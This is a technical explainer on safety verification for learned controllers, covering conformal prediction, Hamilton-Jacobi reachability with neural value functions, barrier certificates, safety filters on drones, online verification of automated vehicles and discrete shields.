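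*Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with a version of scenario optimization that can discard some samples to get a smaller set. Given the same 1,047 runs, conformal prediction leaves 51 outside the set, because its 95% coverage only has to hold on average. Scenario optimization leaves out only six, because the chance of drawing runs that give less than 95% coverage must be at most one in a billion. With 72,347 runs, the two methods leave out similar shares, at 3,616 and 3,231 runs.

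For this stronger guarantee, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak recommend the holdout method or scenario optimization because these methods need fewer samples. They consider conformal prediction useful for correcting a set that fits badly.

### When deployment differs from calibration

Engineers can easily violate exchangeability without noticing. For example, a thousand consecutive pieces of one long flight are not independent runs, because they share the same weather. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) lists dependence over time, changes in the distribution and adaptive data collection among the common causes of violations.

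The controller can also cause the distribution shift. Suppose engineers calibrate a tube for pedestrians' movements while a car keeps well away from them. If the planner then uses the tube to drive closer, the pedestrians may step aside or speed up, so the errors measured during calibration no longer describe their behaviour. Retraining also changes the system's trajectories, so guarantees and holdout test results for the old weights don't carry over to the new ones.

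Testing each version on fresh runs solves this problem but takes more work as the number of versions grows. If a controller changes 100 times and engineers test each version separately with 99% confidence, the chance that at least one test wrongly passes a bad version could be well over half. To keep that chance below 1%, engineers can set b to 0.0001 for each test, which doubles the number of runs per version to 9,206. The runs must be new each time because a controller adjusted to pass a particular set of runs may do unusually well on them.

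Robust conformal prediction allows for a limited shift between calibration and deployment. If no event's probability differs by more than 0.03 between the two, a tube with 98% coverage in calibration has at least 95% coverage in deployment. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* applies a robust method to a robot arm, with calibration and deployment trajectories from two different distributions. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) uses the same idea to compute reachable sets from a learned predictor. It is difficult to know how large the shift will be. If it could be as large as α, the allowed miscoverage rate, the calculation above would require 100% coverage in calibration, which may be impossible with a finite tube.

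Other methods widen the tube when errors start to appear. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* points out that they usually need to observe shifted data or past misses first, and in a safety application the first miss may be a crash. The paper instead proposes choosing calibration data that match the system's long-run behaviour from the start, using an invariant measure, a probability distribution over states that stays the same as the system runs. Changing the controller generally changes this distribution, so engineers would have to calibrate again.

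### Certifying a boat while its thrusters fail

Engineers can also estimate the disturbance during operation and recompute the reachable sets as it changes. Rober, Mahesh and colleagues (2023) tried this on a small unmanned boat in *Online Data-Driven Safety Certification for Systems Subject to Unknown Disturbances*. At each step, an estimator finds the states and disturbances that best explain recent measurements. The method then uses the mean and spread of these disturbances to compute reachable sets with linear bounds similar to CROWN's.

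In the experiment, the boat was travelling at 1 m/s when the team cut both thrusters to 30% of the commanded output. The controller then commanded full power, but the boat could go no faster than 0.7 m/s. The estimator registered the lost thrust as a disturbance, and the reachable sets soon shrank towards the boat to reflect its lower speed. Computing 20 sets, covering the next eight seconds, took about a millisecond on average. This ran on a separate command station, not on the boat's own computers. In a simulation where only the right thruster failed, the sets correctly showed the boat veering off course towards the unsafe region.

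Rober and colleagues prove that their sets contain all the boat's possible future states, assuming that the boat's equations are known apart from the disturbance, that the current estimates are accurate, and that the noise never exceeds a chosen number of standard deviations. If that number is three, Gaussian noise in six variables over 20 steps would exceed the limit at least once in about 28% of eight-second windows. The boat may still stay inside the sets when this happens, but the proof no longer applies. In the experiment, the team also left the controller's waypoint-following program out of the set computation and predicted its commands by simulating a single path.

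The proof also assumes a limit on how much the disturbance can change from one step to the next. A sudden thruster failure can exceed this limit, and for a while afterwards the estimator still averages over measurements from before the failure. A limit high enough to allow for such a jump would make the reachable sets larger even when the thrusters were working.

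## Computing the states from which safety can still be kept

Most of the methods so far analyze a system under a controller that engineers have already chosen. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead finds the states from which no controller could guarantee safety. In the earlier example of a car braking from 20 m/s, these include the states within 25 m of the lorry. The method works for nonlinear systems with disturbances and gives the control action to take in each state.

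### A score for every state

Let l(x) be the signed distance from the state x to the forbidden set, positive outside the set, zero on its boundary and negative inside. Safety can be modelled as a game between the controller and the disturbance, where the score is the smallest value of l along the trajectory. The controller maximizes the score and the disturbance minimizes it. The value function V(x) is the score when both play optimally from x. If V(x) is positive, the controller can keep the system out of the forbidden set whatever the disturbance does.

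To compute V, start with a game that has no steps left. The score is then just the current distance, so V_0(x) = l(x). With k+1 steps left, the score is the smaller of two numbers: l(x) now, which nobody can change, and the smallest l over the remaining k steps. The controller picks an input u, the disturbance responds with w, and a k-step game begins from the new state f(x, u, w). Therefore

V_{k+1}(x) = min( l(x), max over u, min over w of V_k(f(x, u, w)) ).

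The states with V_k(x) ≤ 0 are exactly the set C(k) from the first section, where no choice of control guarantees safety for the next k steps. Extra steps can only lower the score. If the values settle down as k grows, their limit V satisfies the same equation with V on both sides:

V(x) = min( l(x), max over u, min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) ).

Sign conventions differ between papers. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses positive values for unsafe states. *GUARDIAN* (2026) uses positive values for safe states, as this section does, but also counts zero as safe.

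### A braking car on a small grid

A car is d car lengths from a stationary lorry and approaches it at v car lengths per step, where v ranges from 0 to 3. In each step, the car moves v lengths closer before any change in speed. If the controller brakes, the speed falls by 2 on a dry road or by 1 on a wet one, but never below zero. If it doesn't brake, the speed stays the same. The disturbance determines whether the road is wet. The forbidden set is d ≤ 0, and l is equal to d.

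Suppose the car is 4 lengths away at speed 3. V_0 is 4. After one step the car is 1 length away whatever the controller does, so V_1 is 1. V_2 is -1 and V_3 is -2, where the value stays because the car has stopped. A one-step check would have passed this car, although a crash on a wet road was already unavoidable.

The final values are:

| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
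| 1 | 1 | 0 | -2 | -5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | -1 | -4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | -3 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | -2 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | -1 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

We can check any entry with the recursion. From distance 4 and speed 2, braking takes the car to distance 2, with speed 0 on a dry road (value 2) or speed 1 on a wet one (value 1). We assume the worse disturbance, the wet road. Without braking, the car reaches distance 2 still at speed 2, where the value is -1. The controller therefore brakes, and V is the smaller of 4 and 1, which is 1.

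### The equation in continuous time

For a plant that follows a differential equation, let τ be the time remaining and let each step last a short time δ. The state then moves by about δ f(x, u, w), which changes V by about δ ∇V · f(x, u, w). The gradient ∇V lists how quickly V changes with each state variable. Define the Hamiltonian as

H(x, ∇V) = max over u, min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w).

It is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V against the worst disturbance. Substituting this into the recursion and letting δ shrink to zero gives the equation that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, and others in the field solve:

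max( ∂V/∂τ - H(x, ∇V), V - l(x) ) = 0, with V(0, x) = l(x).

This is a variational inequality, in which neither term may be positive and at least one must be zero. Where V = l, the system is already as close to the forbidden set as it will get under perfect play. Elsewhere the closest approach is still to come, and V changes at the rate H as the horizon gets longer. The input u that attains the maximum in H is the best action in that state, so solving the equation also produces a controller.

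### What a grid costs

The traditional way to solve the equation is to store V at the points of a grid and repeatedly update every value. With 100 points per variable, a system with two variables needs 10,000 points, one with four needs 10^8, and one with six needs 10^12. At eight bytes per value, the six-variable grid takes up 8 terabytes, and each update involves evaluating the possible controls and disturbances at every point. The 12-variable quadrotor from the 2026 competition would need 10^24 points.

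This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues say engineers have used grid methods on systems with at most six dimensions. Larger systems are sometimes manageable if they split into parts that can be solved separately, and they mention examples with up to ten dimensions.

### Training a network on the equation

DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin published in 2021, stores V in a neural network instead of a grid. The network takes a state and a time remaining and returns a value. A later version of DeepReach builds the starting condition into the formula:

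V_θ(τ, x) = l(x) + τ N(τ, x).

Here N is the network's output and θ stands for its weights. When τ is zero, V_θ equals l whatever the weights are. Training then works as follows:

1. Draw random states and times.
2. Compute V_θ and its derivatives at those points. Standard machine-learning software can do this without a grid.
3. Substitute them into the variational inequality. The left side should be zero, and whatever is left over is the residual.
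4. Adjust the weights to reduce the average size of the residual, and repeat.

Training starts with short times and gradually moves to longer ones, because V at a longer time depends on V at shorter ones.

Hofgard proves in *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* that a network trained to approximate the value function converges to the true solution everywhere if its training loss goes to zero, provided that a classical solution exists. A classical solution must be smooth, but value functions often have kinks, for example where passing an obstacle on the left is exactly as good as passing it on the right. The loss also never reaches zero in practice.

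A network can reach a low loss and still give a badly wrong answer. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) trained DeepReach on a drone that moves only up and down between a floor and a ceiling 3 m apart. Although this is among the simplest such problems, the mean squared error was 7.81, a typical error of about 2.8 m. On a racing car with seven state variables, the network settled on V = l, as if the car could stop or turn instantly. This answer has zero residual wherever the car can avoid getting closer to the kerb at that moment, so the error raises the loss only in the remaining states.

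### Adding simulated examples

Feng and colleagues improved the training by giving the network approximate target values, which they computed with model predictive control (MPC), a method that chooses actions by simulating possible futures. From a random state, their program tries 100 control sequences, scores each by the smallest l along its trajectory, and keeps the sequence with the highest score. It then tries 100 variations of that sequence, and so on for ten rounds. The final score is an estimate of V that tends to be too low, because the search may miss a better sequence. The best trajectory also provides an estimate for every later state on it, without further simulation.

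The network first learns from these estimates alone, then from both the estimates and the residual. As training moves to longer times, the program recomputes the estimates using the value function learned so far. A final phase gives 100 times the usual weight to states that the network classifies as safe but that were unsafe in the simulation.

The table shows the share of the state space that each method could certify as safe, after a statistical correction that limits the failure rate to 0.1%.

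| System | State variables | DeepReach alone | MPC estimates alone | Both | Training time for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus a motor setting | 0% | 0% | 24.6% | 0.1 h |
| Racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.1% | 5 h |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.3% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 3 h |

A grid method can still compute the drone's true safe set, which covers 26.2% of the state space, so the combined method found nearly all of that set. For the quadrotor, the forbidden set alone takes up 3.1% of the state space, so no method could have certified more than 96.9% as safe.

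Training time depended more on the difficulty of the problem than on the number of variables, since the car took longer than the quadrotor. The car also needed far more simulated data. The method certified nothing with 150,000 starting states, 53% with 210,000, and 76% with 300,000.

Feng and colleagues also tested a 40-variable system, where the combined method recovered 97% of the true set, compared with 38% for DeepReach alone. The system is simpler than its size suggests, because one variable influences the other 39 and those don't influence each other. The true solution was available for comparison because the system splits into small parts.

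None of these tests included a disturbance, which is the controller's opponent in the game. Givens and colleagues describe a later method, MADR, whose simulations include a disturbance that always pushes in the direction that lowers the current estimate of V.

### Making the errors fall on the safe side

Engineers lose a usable state if the network's value for it is too low, and they may treat an unsafe state as safe if the value is too high. DeepReach penalizes both errors equally, while ConDR, the method of Givens and colleagues, treats them differently.

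ConDR writes the value as V_θ(τ, x) = l(x) - τ S(τ, x), where S is a network output that is always positive. V_θ therefore never exceeds l, so no state in the forbidden set can count as safe, however badly training goes. Derajić (2026) uses the same idea for robots in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, with a network that learns only how much to subtract from the distance.

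ConDR's main training loss penalizes the network only when the term ∂V/∂τ - H rises above -ε, where ε is a chosen safety margin. With this loss alone, the network could classify every state as unsafe, because a steeply falling V_θ easily keeps the term below -ε. Givens and colleagues therefore add a term that pushes V_θ up until one of the two conditions in the variational inequality is only just satisfied.

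They prove that the exact solution of this shifted problem never exceeds the true V and is at most ετ below it. With a margin of 0.05 and a horizon of 1, the value is too low by at most 0.05. The same margin can compensate for an error of up to ε in the Hamiltonian if the model of the plant is wrong, but only if training has fully achieved the margin. Any part of the margin that compensates for training errors cannot also compensate for modelling errors.

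A trained network only approximates the exact solution. If ∂V/∂τ - H never exceeds some δ, engineers can restore the guarantee by treating a state as safe only when V_θ is above δT, where T is the horizon. But Givens and colleagues acknowledge that any such δ is a probabilistic estimate, because training and testing cover only a finite number of points. They report that in tests on four systems with 3 to 13 variables, ConDR classified fewer unsafe states as safe and led to fewer collisions than DeepReach or MADR.

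### Learning the value by trial and error

Reinforcement learning can estimate V without equations for the plant, using only records of which state followed which action. But adjusting a network until the two sides of the recursion agree may not produce the correct V, because V appears on both sides and the recursion has many solutions. For example, any constant below the smallest value of l is a solution, since both sides then equal that constant. A network could therefore satisfy the equation perfectly while classifying every state as unsafe.

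Jaime Fisac and colleagues solved this problem in 2019 with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

V(x) = (1 - γ) l(x) + γ min( l(x), max over u, min over w of V(f(x, u, w)) ).

This equation has only one solution. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that it is a contraction, meaning each update brings any two guesses closer together by at least a factor of γ, so repeated updates lead to the same answer from any starting point. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) credits this discounted version with extending the method to high-dimensional systems.

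However, discounting makes some unsafe states look safe. In the braking example, a car 6 lengths away at speed 3 has V = 0, because on a wet road it stops only when it touches the lorry. With γ = 0.9, the discounted value is 6 - 5.049, or about 0.95, so the car counts as safe. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the value to 0.10, which is still positive.

The highest-dimensional results also tend to omit the adversarial disturbance. In Ganai and colleagues' table, one reinforcement-learning method handles a 112-dimensional state, mostly lidar readings, but assumes no disturbance. The listed methods that face only an adversarial disturbance handle at most ten dimensions. Training a controller and a disturbance against each other is difficult because each keeps changing while the other learns. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) identifies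 this as a weakness of earlier work. It presents a method that keeps the disturbance and extends the horizon one short window at a time, and it reports accurate value functions for problems with up to 80 dimensions.

### Why a good fit is not a proof

A set of states is safe to operate in if none of them is forbidden and, from each of them, the controller can keep the next state in the set. The set where the true V is positive meets both conditions. If a network approximates V, even closely, the set where its output is positive may still break either condition at a few states, and one such state can be enough for the system to leave the set and fail.

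Yang and colleagues found an example in a value network that another group had trained for a four-legged robot. They started a simulated run from a state that the network classified as safe, but the value gradually changed to unsafe during the run, and the robot hit an obstacle. A safety filter that relied on this network would have accepted the starting state.

#### Raising the threshold

One repair is to accept a state only if V_θ exceeds a threshold δ instead of zero. Engineers run the learned controller from many random states and raise δ until failures from states above it are rare enough. Feng and colleagues used conformal prediction to set δ so that at most 0.1% of the accepted states are unsafe, allowing a one in 10^16 chance that the sample was misleading. By the no-violation bound from the previous section, this takes about 36,800 runs without a failure. The racing car needed a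 threshold of 0.12. For the vertical drone with DeepReach alone, no threshold was high enough, which is why its certified share was zero.

Like other sampling bounds, this one allows a small set of bad states that the system might visit often.

Smith and colleagues make a similar check while their racing drone is flying. The drone's value function covers both avoiding forbidden states and reaching a goal, which is a position ahead of its opponent. The program simulates the learned policy from one starting state and records the safety margin at each moment. It then subtracts the most that the margin could change for a nearby start, calculated from the previous section's limit on how far nearby trajectories can drift apart. If the run still reaches the goal safely with the reduced margins, the program certifies the small region around that start.

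The certified region leaves out many safe states. When the drone is outside it, the program places a ball around the nearest point on the region's edge and simulates flights from 158 starting states inside the ball. If any fail, the program shrinks the ball to exclude them and tries again with new starting states. If the drone is inside the final ball, it can still use the learned policy. In 50 simulated races, the slower backup controller ran in 38% of the steps.

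Two simplifications weaken these certificates. To estimate the drift, the program repeats the same commands for the nearby start instead of letting the policy react to the changed state. The stated confidence also does not account for the extra chance of passing by luck each time the program tries again with a smaller ball. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole procedure to future work.

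#### Proving the two conditions

Yang and colleagues instead prove that a network meets both conditions in every state. They keep the controller fixed and leave out disturbances, so each condition involves a single step of the closed loop. The networks use ReLUs, and a verifier can represent each ReLU with a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on. It then uses mixed-integer linear programming to search for a state that breaks a condition, such as one that V_θ classifies as safe but whose successor it classifies as unsafe. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the condition holds everywhere.

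A newly trained network has many counterexamples, but each run of the verifier finds only one. The method therefore uses a faster search that follows the slope of V_θ to find counterexamples in batches. It adjusts the network to remove them, and runs the verifier only when the search finds no more. If the verifier finds another counterexample, training resumes.

Two further changes made the method practical. Training on counterexamples tends to shrink the safe set, sometimes to nothing, so the program looks for allowed states that enter the set in one step and expands the set to include them. The program also favours networks in which neighbouring states activate the same ReLUs, which leaves fewer cases for the verifier to check. A quadrotor task that exceeded the two-hour limit without this second change had a final proof time of 2.9 seconds with it.

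The method succeeded on all nine tasks in its benchmark. The last column shows how much of the true safe set, estimated from simulations, lies inside the verified set.

| Task | State variables | Removing counterexamples | Final proof | Share of safe states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | 29 s | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | 31 s | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | 175 s | 12 s | 91% |
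| Lane keeping | 4 | 185 s | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 4 | 55 s | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 83 s | 172 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | 322 s | 48 s | 59% |
| Robot dog | 5 | 334 s | 312 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | 854 s | 5.5 s | 40% |

Every task took less than 15 minutes on an eight-core desktop processor, not counting the initial training, but the networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. On the cart and the robot arm, a filter based on the verified set would also reject more than half of the states in which the controller is actually safe.

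The proofs cover less than the full game, because the controller is fixed and has no opponent. For the nonlinear plants, Yang and colleagues also replaced the equations of motion with a neural network trained to approximate them. The proof therefore applies to the network, and they leave its difference from the real plant to future work. None of the tasks has more than six variables, which is about the limit for grids, so the proofs have so far not reached the larger systems for which researchers adopted neural value functions. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) builds on the same procedure and searches the whole state space more systematically for counterexamples, which may make the final proof easier.

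### Barrier certificates

Engineers who don't need the largest safe set can use a barrier certificate, a function B that only has to meet two conditions. B must be zero or negative everywhere in the forbidden set, and from every state where B is positive, some control must keep it positive whatever the disturbance does. If the system starts where B is positive, the controller can then keep it there forever. For the braking car, B = d - 3v works. If the car brakes on a wet road, d falls by v and 3v falls by 3 (unless the car has already stopped), so B changes by 3 - v, which is never negative at speeds up to 3, and a dry road only helps. This argument replaces the whole table of values, but it certifies fewer states. At speed 3 it requires a distance of at least 10 car lengths, although 7 would be enough.

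For complicated systems, engineers often train a network to serve as B, and that network needs the same kind of verification as a learned V. Feng and colleagues compared their method with a neural barrier function on the racing car, and the barrier's supposedly safe set overlapped heavily with the area off the track. Yang and colleagues note that their two conditions, with minor changes, can also verify barrier functions, because any certificate of this kind must describe a set that contains no forbidden states and that the system never leaves.

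## Letting a system learn inside a verified safe set

A controller that keeps learning after deployment keeps changing its weights, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones. One way around this is to leave the learner unverified and check its actions instead. Engineers compute a safe set in advance, such as the states where the value function V from the previous section is positive. A component called a safety filter then stands between the learner and the plant and chooses the input u by a simple rule:

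u = the learner's action if V(x) > 0, and u = u\*(x) otherwise.

Here u\*(x) is the safe action, the input that does most to raise V when the disturbance takes its worst value.

### Why the learner's behaviour does not matter

A physical system moves continuously, so it can't get from a positive V to a negative one without passing through zero. At zero the filter applies the safe action, and V then doesn't fall, whatever value the disturbance takes within its declared set. The system therefore never reaches a state with negative V. (This argument counts a state with V = 0 as safe.)

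The safety argument holds however the learner picks its actions, even if the learner is untrained, rewrites its weights every second or contains a bug. It requires the model, the disturbance set and the computed V to be correct, and the sensors to measure the state accurately.

A discrete filter, which acts only at fixed times, should pass an action only if V stays positive in the next state for every possible disturbance. On the small grid, V is 1 when the braking car is 4 lengths from the lorry at speed 2, so the rule above would pass any action. But without braking, the car would next be in a state where V is -1, so the discrete filter would make it brake. At distance 6 and the same speed, the filter would leave the choice to the learner, because V would be 1 in the next state even without braking.

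Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, require such a filter to keep the system safe with high probability, work with any learning algorithm, and intervene only when necessary. They replace a dangerous action with the full safe action because it raises V the most, which leaves more room for error if the model is wrong. Using the nearest acceptable action instead would interfere less.

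### Learning the disturbance from flight data

A disturbance set that is too small makes the filter's guarantee worthless. One that is too large shrinks the safe set, sometimes to nothing, and leaves the learner little room to practise. In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, proposed estimating the disturbance from data while the system operates. Fisac and colleagues extended the method. Both papers treat the disturbance as an unknown function d(x) of the state and test the idea on small four-rotor drones that move up and down in a room. The procedure is:

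1. Fly for a while under a cautious disturbance set, recording the states, the commands and the drone's acceleration.
2. Subtract the acceleration that the model predicts. The remainder is a noisy measurement of d at each state visited.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to these measurements. It gives a mean m(x) and a standard deviation s(x) for the disturbance at every state, including states the drone has never visited.
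4. Take the band from m(x) - z s(x) to m(x) + z s(x) as the new disturbance set. Akametalu and colleagues used z = 2. Fisac and colleagues used a 95% band, for which z is 1.96.
5. Recompute V on a grid using the new band, and give the filter the new table.

A Gaussian process assumes that the disturbances at any group of states follow a joint normal distribution, with stronger correlation between states that are closer together. Suppose that before any flight the disturbance has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 m/s² everywhere, so the band is ±1.96. The drone then measures a disturbance of exactly 1 m/s² in one state. In a nearby state with correlation 0.9, the mean becomes 0.9 and the standard deviation falls to √(1 - 0.9²) = 0.44, so the band runs from about 0.05 to 1.75. In a distant state with correlation 0.1, the band runs from -1.85 to 2.05, hardly narrower than before. The rate at which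 correlation falls with distance is also estimated from the data, and the estimate can be badly wrong when there are few data.

The 95% applies to each state separately, so the chance that the band is right at every state on the edge of the safe set can be much lower. Fisac and colleagues define this joint probability, but the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at once. Their experiments therefore check the band only at the drone's current state, which gives a weaker guarantee.

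The method also assumes that the disturbance is always the same in the same state, which isn't true of wind. For conditions that change slowly, Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as another input to the Gaussian process, so that old measurements count for less. They also assume that the disturbance's effect doesn't depend on the controller's command, though they say the theory doesn't require this. This assumption helps a learner because measurements made under one policy then remain valid under the next.

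### Why the safe set can grow or shrink

Suppose a drone is falling at 2 m/s. Full thrust would slow it at 5 m/s², but a disturbance may reduce that deceleration by up to 1.5 m/s². The drone then needs 2²/(2 × 3.5) = 0.57 m to stop, so any lower height at that speed is outside the safe set. If flight data lower the bound on the disturbance to 0.5 m/s², the drone needs 0.44 m and the safe set grows. If the data reveal a stronger downdraught near the floor and raise the bound to 2.5 m/s², the drone needs 0.80 m and the safe set shrinks.

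When the safe set shrinks, the drone can end up outside it. If the drone is 0.6 m up and falling at 2 m/s when the computer installs the new table, V becomes negative. The filter applies the safe action, here full thrust, whenever V isn't positive, but this no longer guarantees that the drone will stay above the floor. With a disturbance of 1.5 m/s², the drone would stop 3 cm above the floor, but with one of 2 m/s² it would hit the floor.

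Engineers can reduce this risk by restricting the system to a smaller safe set before a new table is ready. For any level c of zero or more, the set of states with V ≥ c is invariant under the safe action, as long as the band is correct along that set's boundary. Errors in the band elsewhere don't matter, because the system can leave only through the boundary. When a measured disturbance comes close to the edge of the band, the filter of Akametalu and colleagues raises its threshold from zero to the current value of V and applies the safe action. The drone stays safe if the band is correct along the boundary of at least one level set between zero and the new threshold. The threshold does not fall until the next recomputation. Fisac and colleagues instead let the learner resume as soon as confidence in the band recovers.

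### What happened in the air

Akametalu and colleagues deliberately gave a drone a 60-second altitude path that went beyond the permitted range of 0.5 to 2.8 m. On the first flight, the filter used a cautious band of possible disturbances and kept the drone within the range. The band learned from that flight was too narrow in places, so the second safe set was too large. Five seconds into the second flight, the drone measured a disturbance near the edge of the new band, and the filter raised its threshold, which shrank the safe set. This happened several times, and the drone stayed inside the smaller set. The safe set recomputed after the second flight lay between the first two.

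They then started with a band that was ten times narrower than the original and wrong everywhere. This time the new filter kept the drone's path within the limits. An ordinary filter, which never compared its band with the measurements, let the drone hit the ground twice. The new filter kept raising its threshold until the drone hovered around the state with the highest V on the grid, where it stayed until the computer had a better model. No proof guaranteed that the drone would stay safe, because the measured disturbances already lay outside the band.

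Fisac and colleagues first gave the learner a harder test. Its weights all started at zero, so its first command in mid-air was to switch the motors off. The drone fell to the edge of the safe set, where the filter applied full thrust. For a while the drone hovered near the floor, with the filter repeatedly taking over. At about 40 seconds the learner got the drone to climb towards its target, and by 60 seconds it was roughly following the required path, which alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The drone never crashed, and the band was fixed at ±1.5 m/s² throughout.

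In the second experiment, the band changed during the flight. After ten seconds of data, the computer took about two seconds to produce a new safe set, which turned out to be too large. The drone soon measured disturbances near the edge of the band, and the filter kept it away from the floor. A later model, based on 20 seconds of data, gave a safe set between the first two in size, and the learner resumed following the low part of the path. The drone eventually left the original safe set, but it never left the final one, even before the computer had computed it.

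In the last experiment, the team switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. It blew at a lighter drone from the side, most strongly near the ground. Until then, the model's errors had stayed well within the band of ±2 m/s². The drone repeatedly struck the ground without the check on measurements, but stayed out of the affected region when the check was on.

These are individual flights with two or three state variables and a motion-capture system measuring the drone's position. They show that the mechanism works on real hardware, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

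### Verifying each plan of an automated vehicle

For a car in traffic, engineers can't prepare a table of safe states, because the forbidden set depends on who else is on the road. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, point out that even if engineers grouped similar traffic situations together, there would be too many to verify in advance. Their framework instead verifies each planned trajectory while the car is driving. The car always keeps a verified fallback manoeuvre in store, such as braking to a stop. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) describes the cycle:

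1. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next interval. It may be a neural network or any other program.
2. The verifier computes, for each other road user, an over-approximation of all the places it could be at each moment.
3. The verifier checks that the car can follow the proposal for one interval and then still carry out a fallback manoeuvre without touching any of these places.
4. If the check succeeds, the car follows the proposal and stores the new fallback.
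5. If it fails, the program moves the intended acceleration gradually towards that of the stored fallback and checks again. If nothing passes, the car carries out the stored fallback.

The stored fallback needs no new proof, because one cycle earlier the verifier checked all of it against everything other road users might do, and what they have done since is one of those possibilities. By induction, a car that starts with a verified fallback always has one, regardless of what the learner does.

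Checking only one plan and one fallback from the car's current state takes far less computation than computing a value function. But it misses some safe options. If the search for a fallback is too limited, the car has to brake even though another manoeuvre would have kept it safe.

The choice of fallback also affects how many plans pass, because the verifier has to predict the traffic until the car has stopped. A car at 15 m/s stops in 1.9 seconds if it brakes at 8 m/s², but comfortable braking at 3 m/s² takes 5 seconds. Another car that may accelerate at 2 m/s² could be 3.5 m further along than at constant speed after 1.9 seconds, and 25 m further after 5 seconds. Fewer plans pass when these predictions cover more of the road. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range* warns that fallbacks designed for too much comfort will probably make the car drive too cautiously.

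#### What "legally safe" assumes

An automated car could not drive if it had to plan for anything other drivers might do. An oncoming car on a country road passes within a few metres, and no manoeuvre can avoid it if it swerves at the last moment. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a review, notes that a planner that expects every nearby driver to try to hit the car would predict a collision every few seconds in dense traffic.

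*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) proposes a standard called legal safety. A vehicle is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The predicted sets therefore include an oncoming car that speeds up or brakes hard, but not one that illegally crosses the centre line. The verifier runs on top of an existing planner and supplies a fallback in critical situations. Pek and colleagues tested it on such situations in urban traffic.

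The 2022 review describes the aim of legal safety as ensuring that no liability falls on the automated vehicle. If another driver runs a red light, a legally safe car may still be in a collision, and its occupants may be hurt. The review compares legal safety with responsibility-sensitive safety, a proposal from the company Mobileye that assumes other drivers follow agreed common sense. Both require somebody to decide what counts as acceptable driving, and the review notes that different beliefs about how aggressive other drivers are lead to different safe sets.

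*SanDRA* (2025) applies reachability analysis to a car whose driving decisions come from a large language model. It checks manoeuvres against the most likely movements of other cars to rule out traffic violations, and against all their possible movements to rule out collisions. The car always has a fallback, and the guarantee holds as long as the other cars behave within the assumed rules and models.

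#### How fast the check must be

In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) tried their method in test drives with a real car at Carnegie Mellon University. But a car that replans 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds to compute and verify each plan. Pek and Althoff later wrote that existing online methods were still too slow for this rate, that many had no fallback when a plan failed, and that none could rule out collisions for arbitrary plans over an unlimited time.

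The computation needed per cycle also varies, because a busy junction has many more road users than a quiet road. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* handles this by starting with a coarse model that gives a quick, cautious answer, then refining the model for as long as time allows. If time runs out, the car may brake unnecessarily, but its latest answer is still sound.

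### Shields for discrete systems

Engineers often call a safety filter a shield when the system has a finite number of states. A shield is a table that lists the permitted actions in each state. To build it, a program computes the backward sets C(j) described in the first section until they stop growing, which must happen eventually because the number of states is finite. The final set is called the losing set, and the shield permits an action only if none of its possible outcomes is in that set.

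Suppose a warehouse robot must never run out of battery away from its charger. Each step uses one or two units of charge, even if the robot stands still. From s steps away, the robot needs at least 2s units to be sure of getting back, so every state with less is losing. If it is 10 steps away with 23 units, moving outwards could leave it 11 steps away with 21 units, one too few. The shield therefore blocks that move, but would allow it if the robot had 24 units.

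A simpler filter might block only actions that could empty the battery at the next step. It would let the robot wander 10 steps out with 3 units left, too few to get back. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that an action may cause a failure many steps later.

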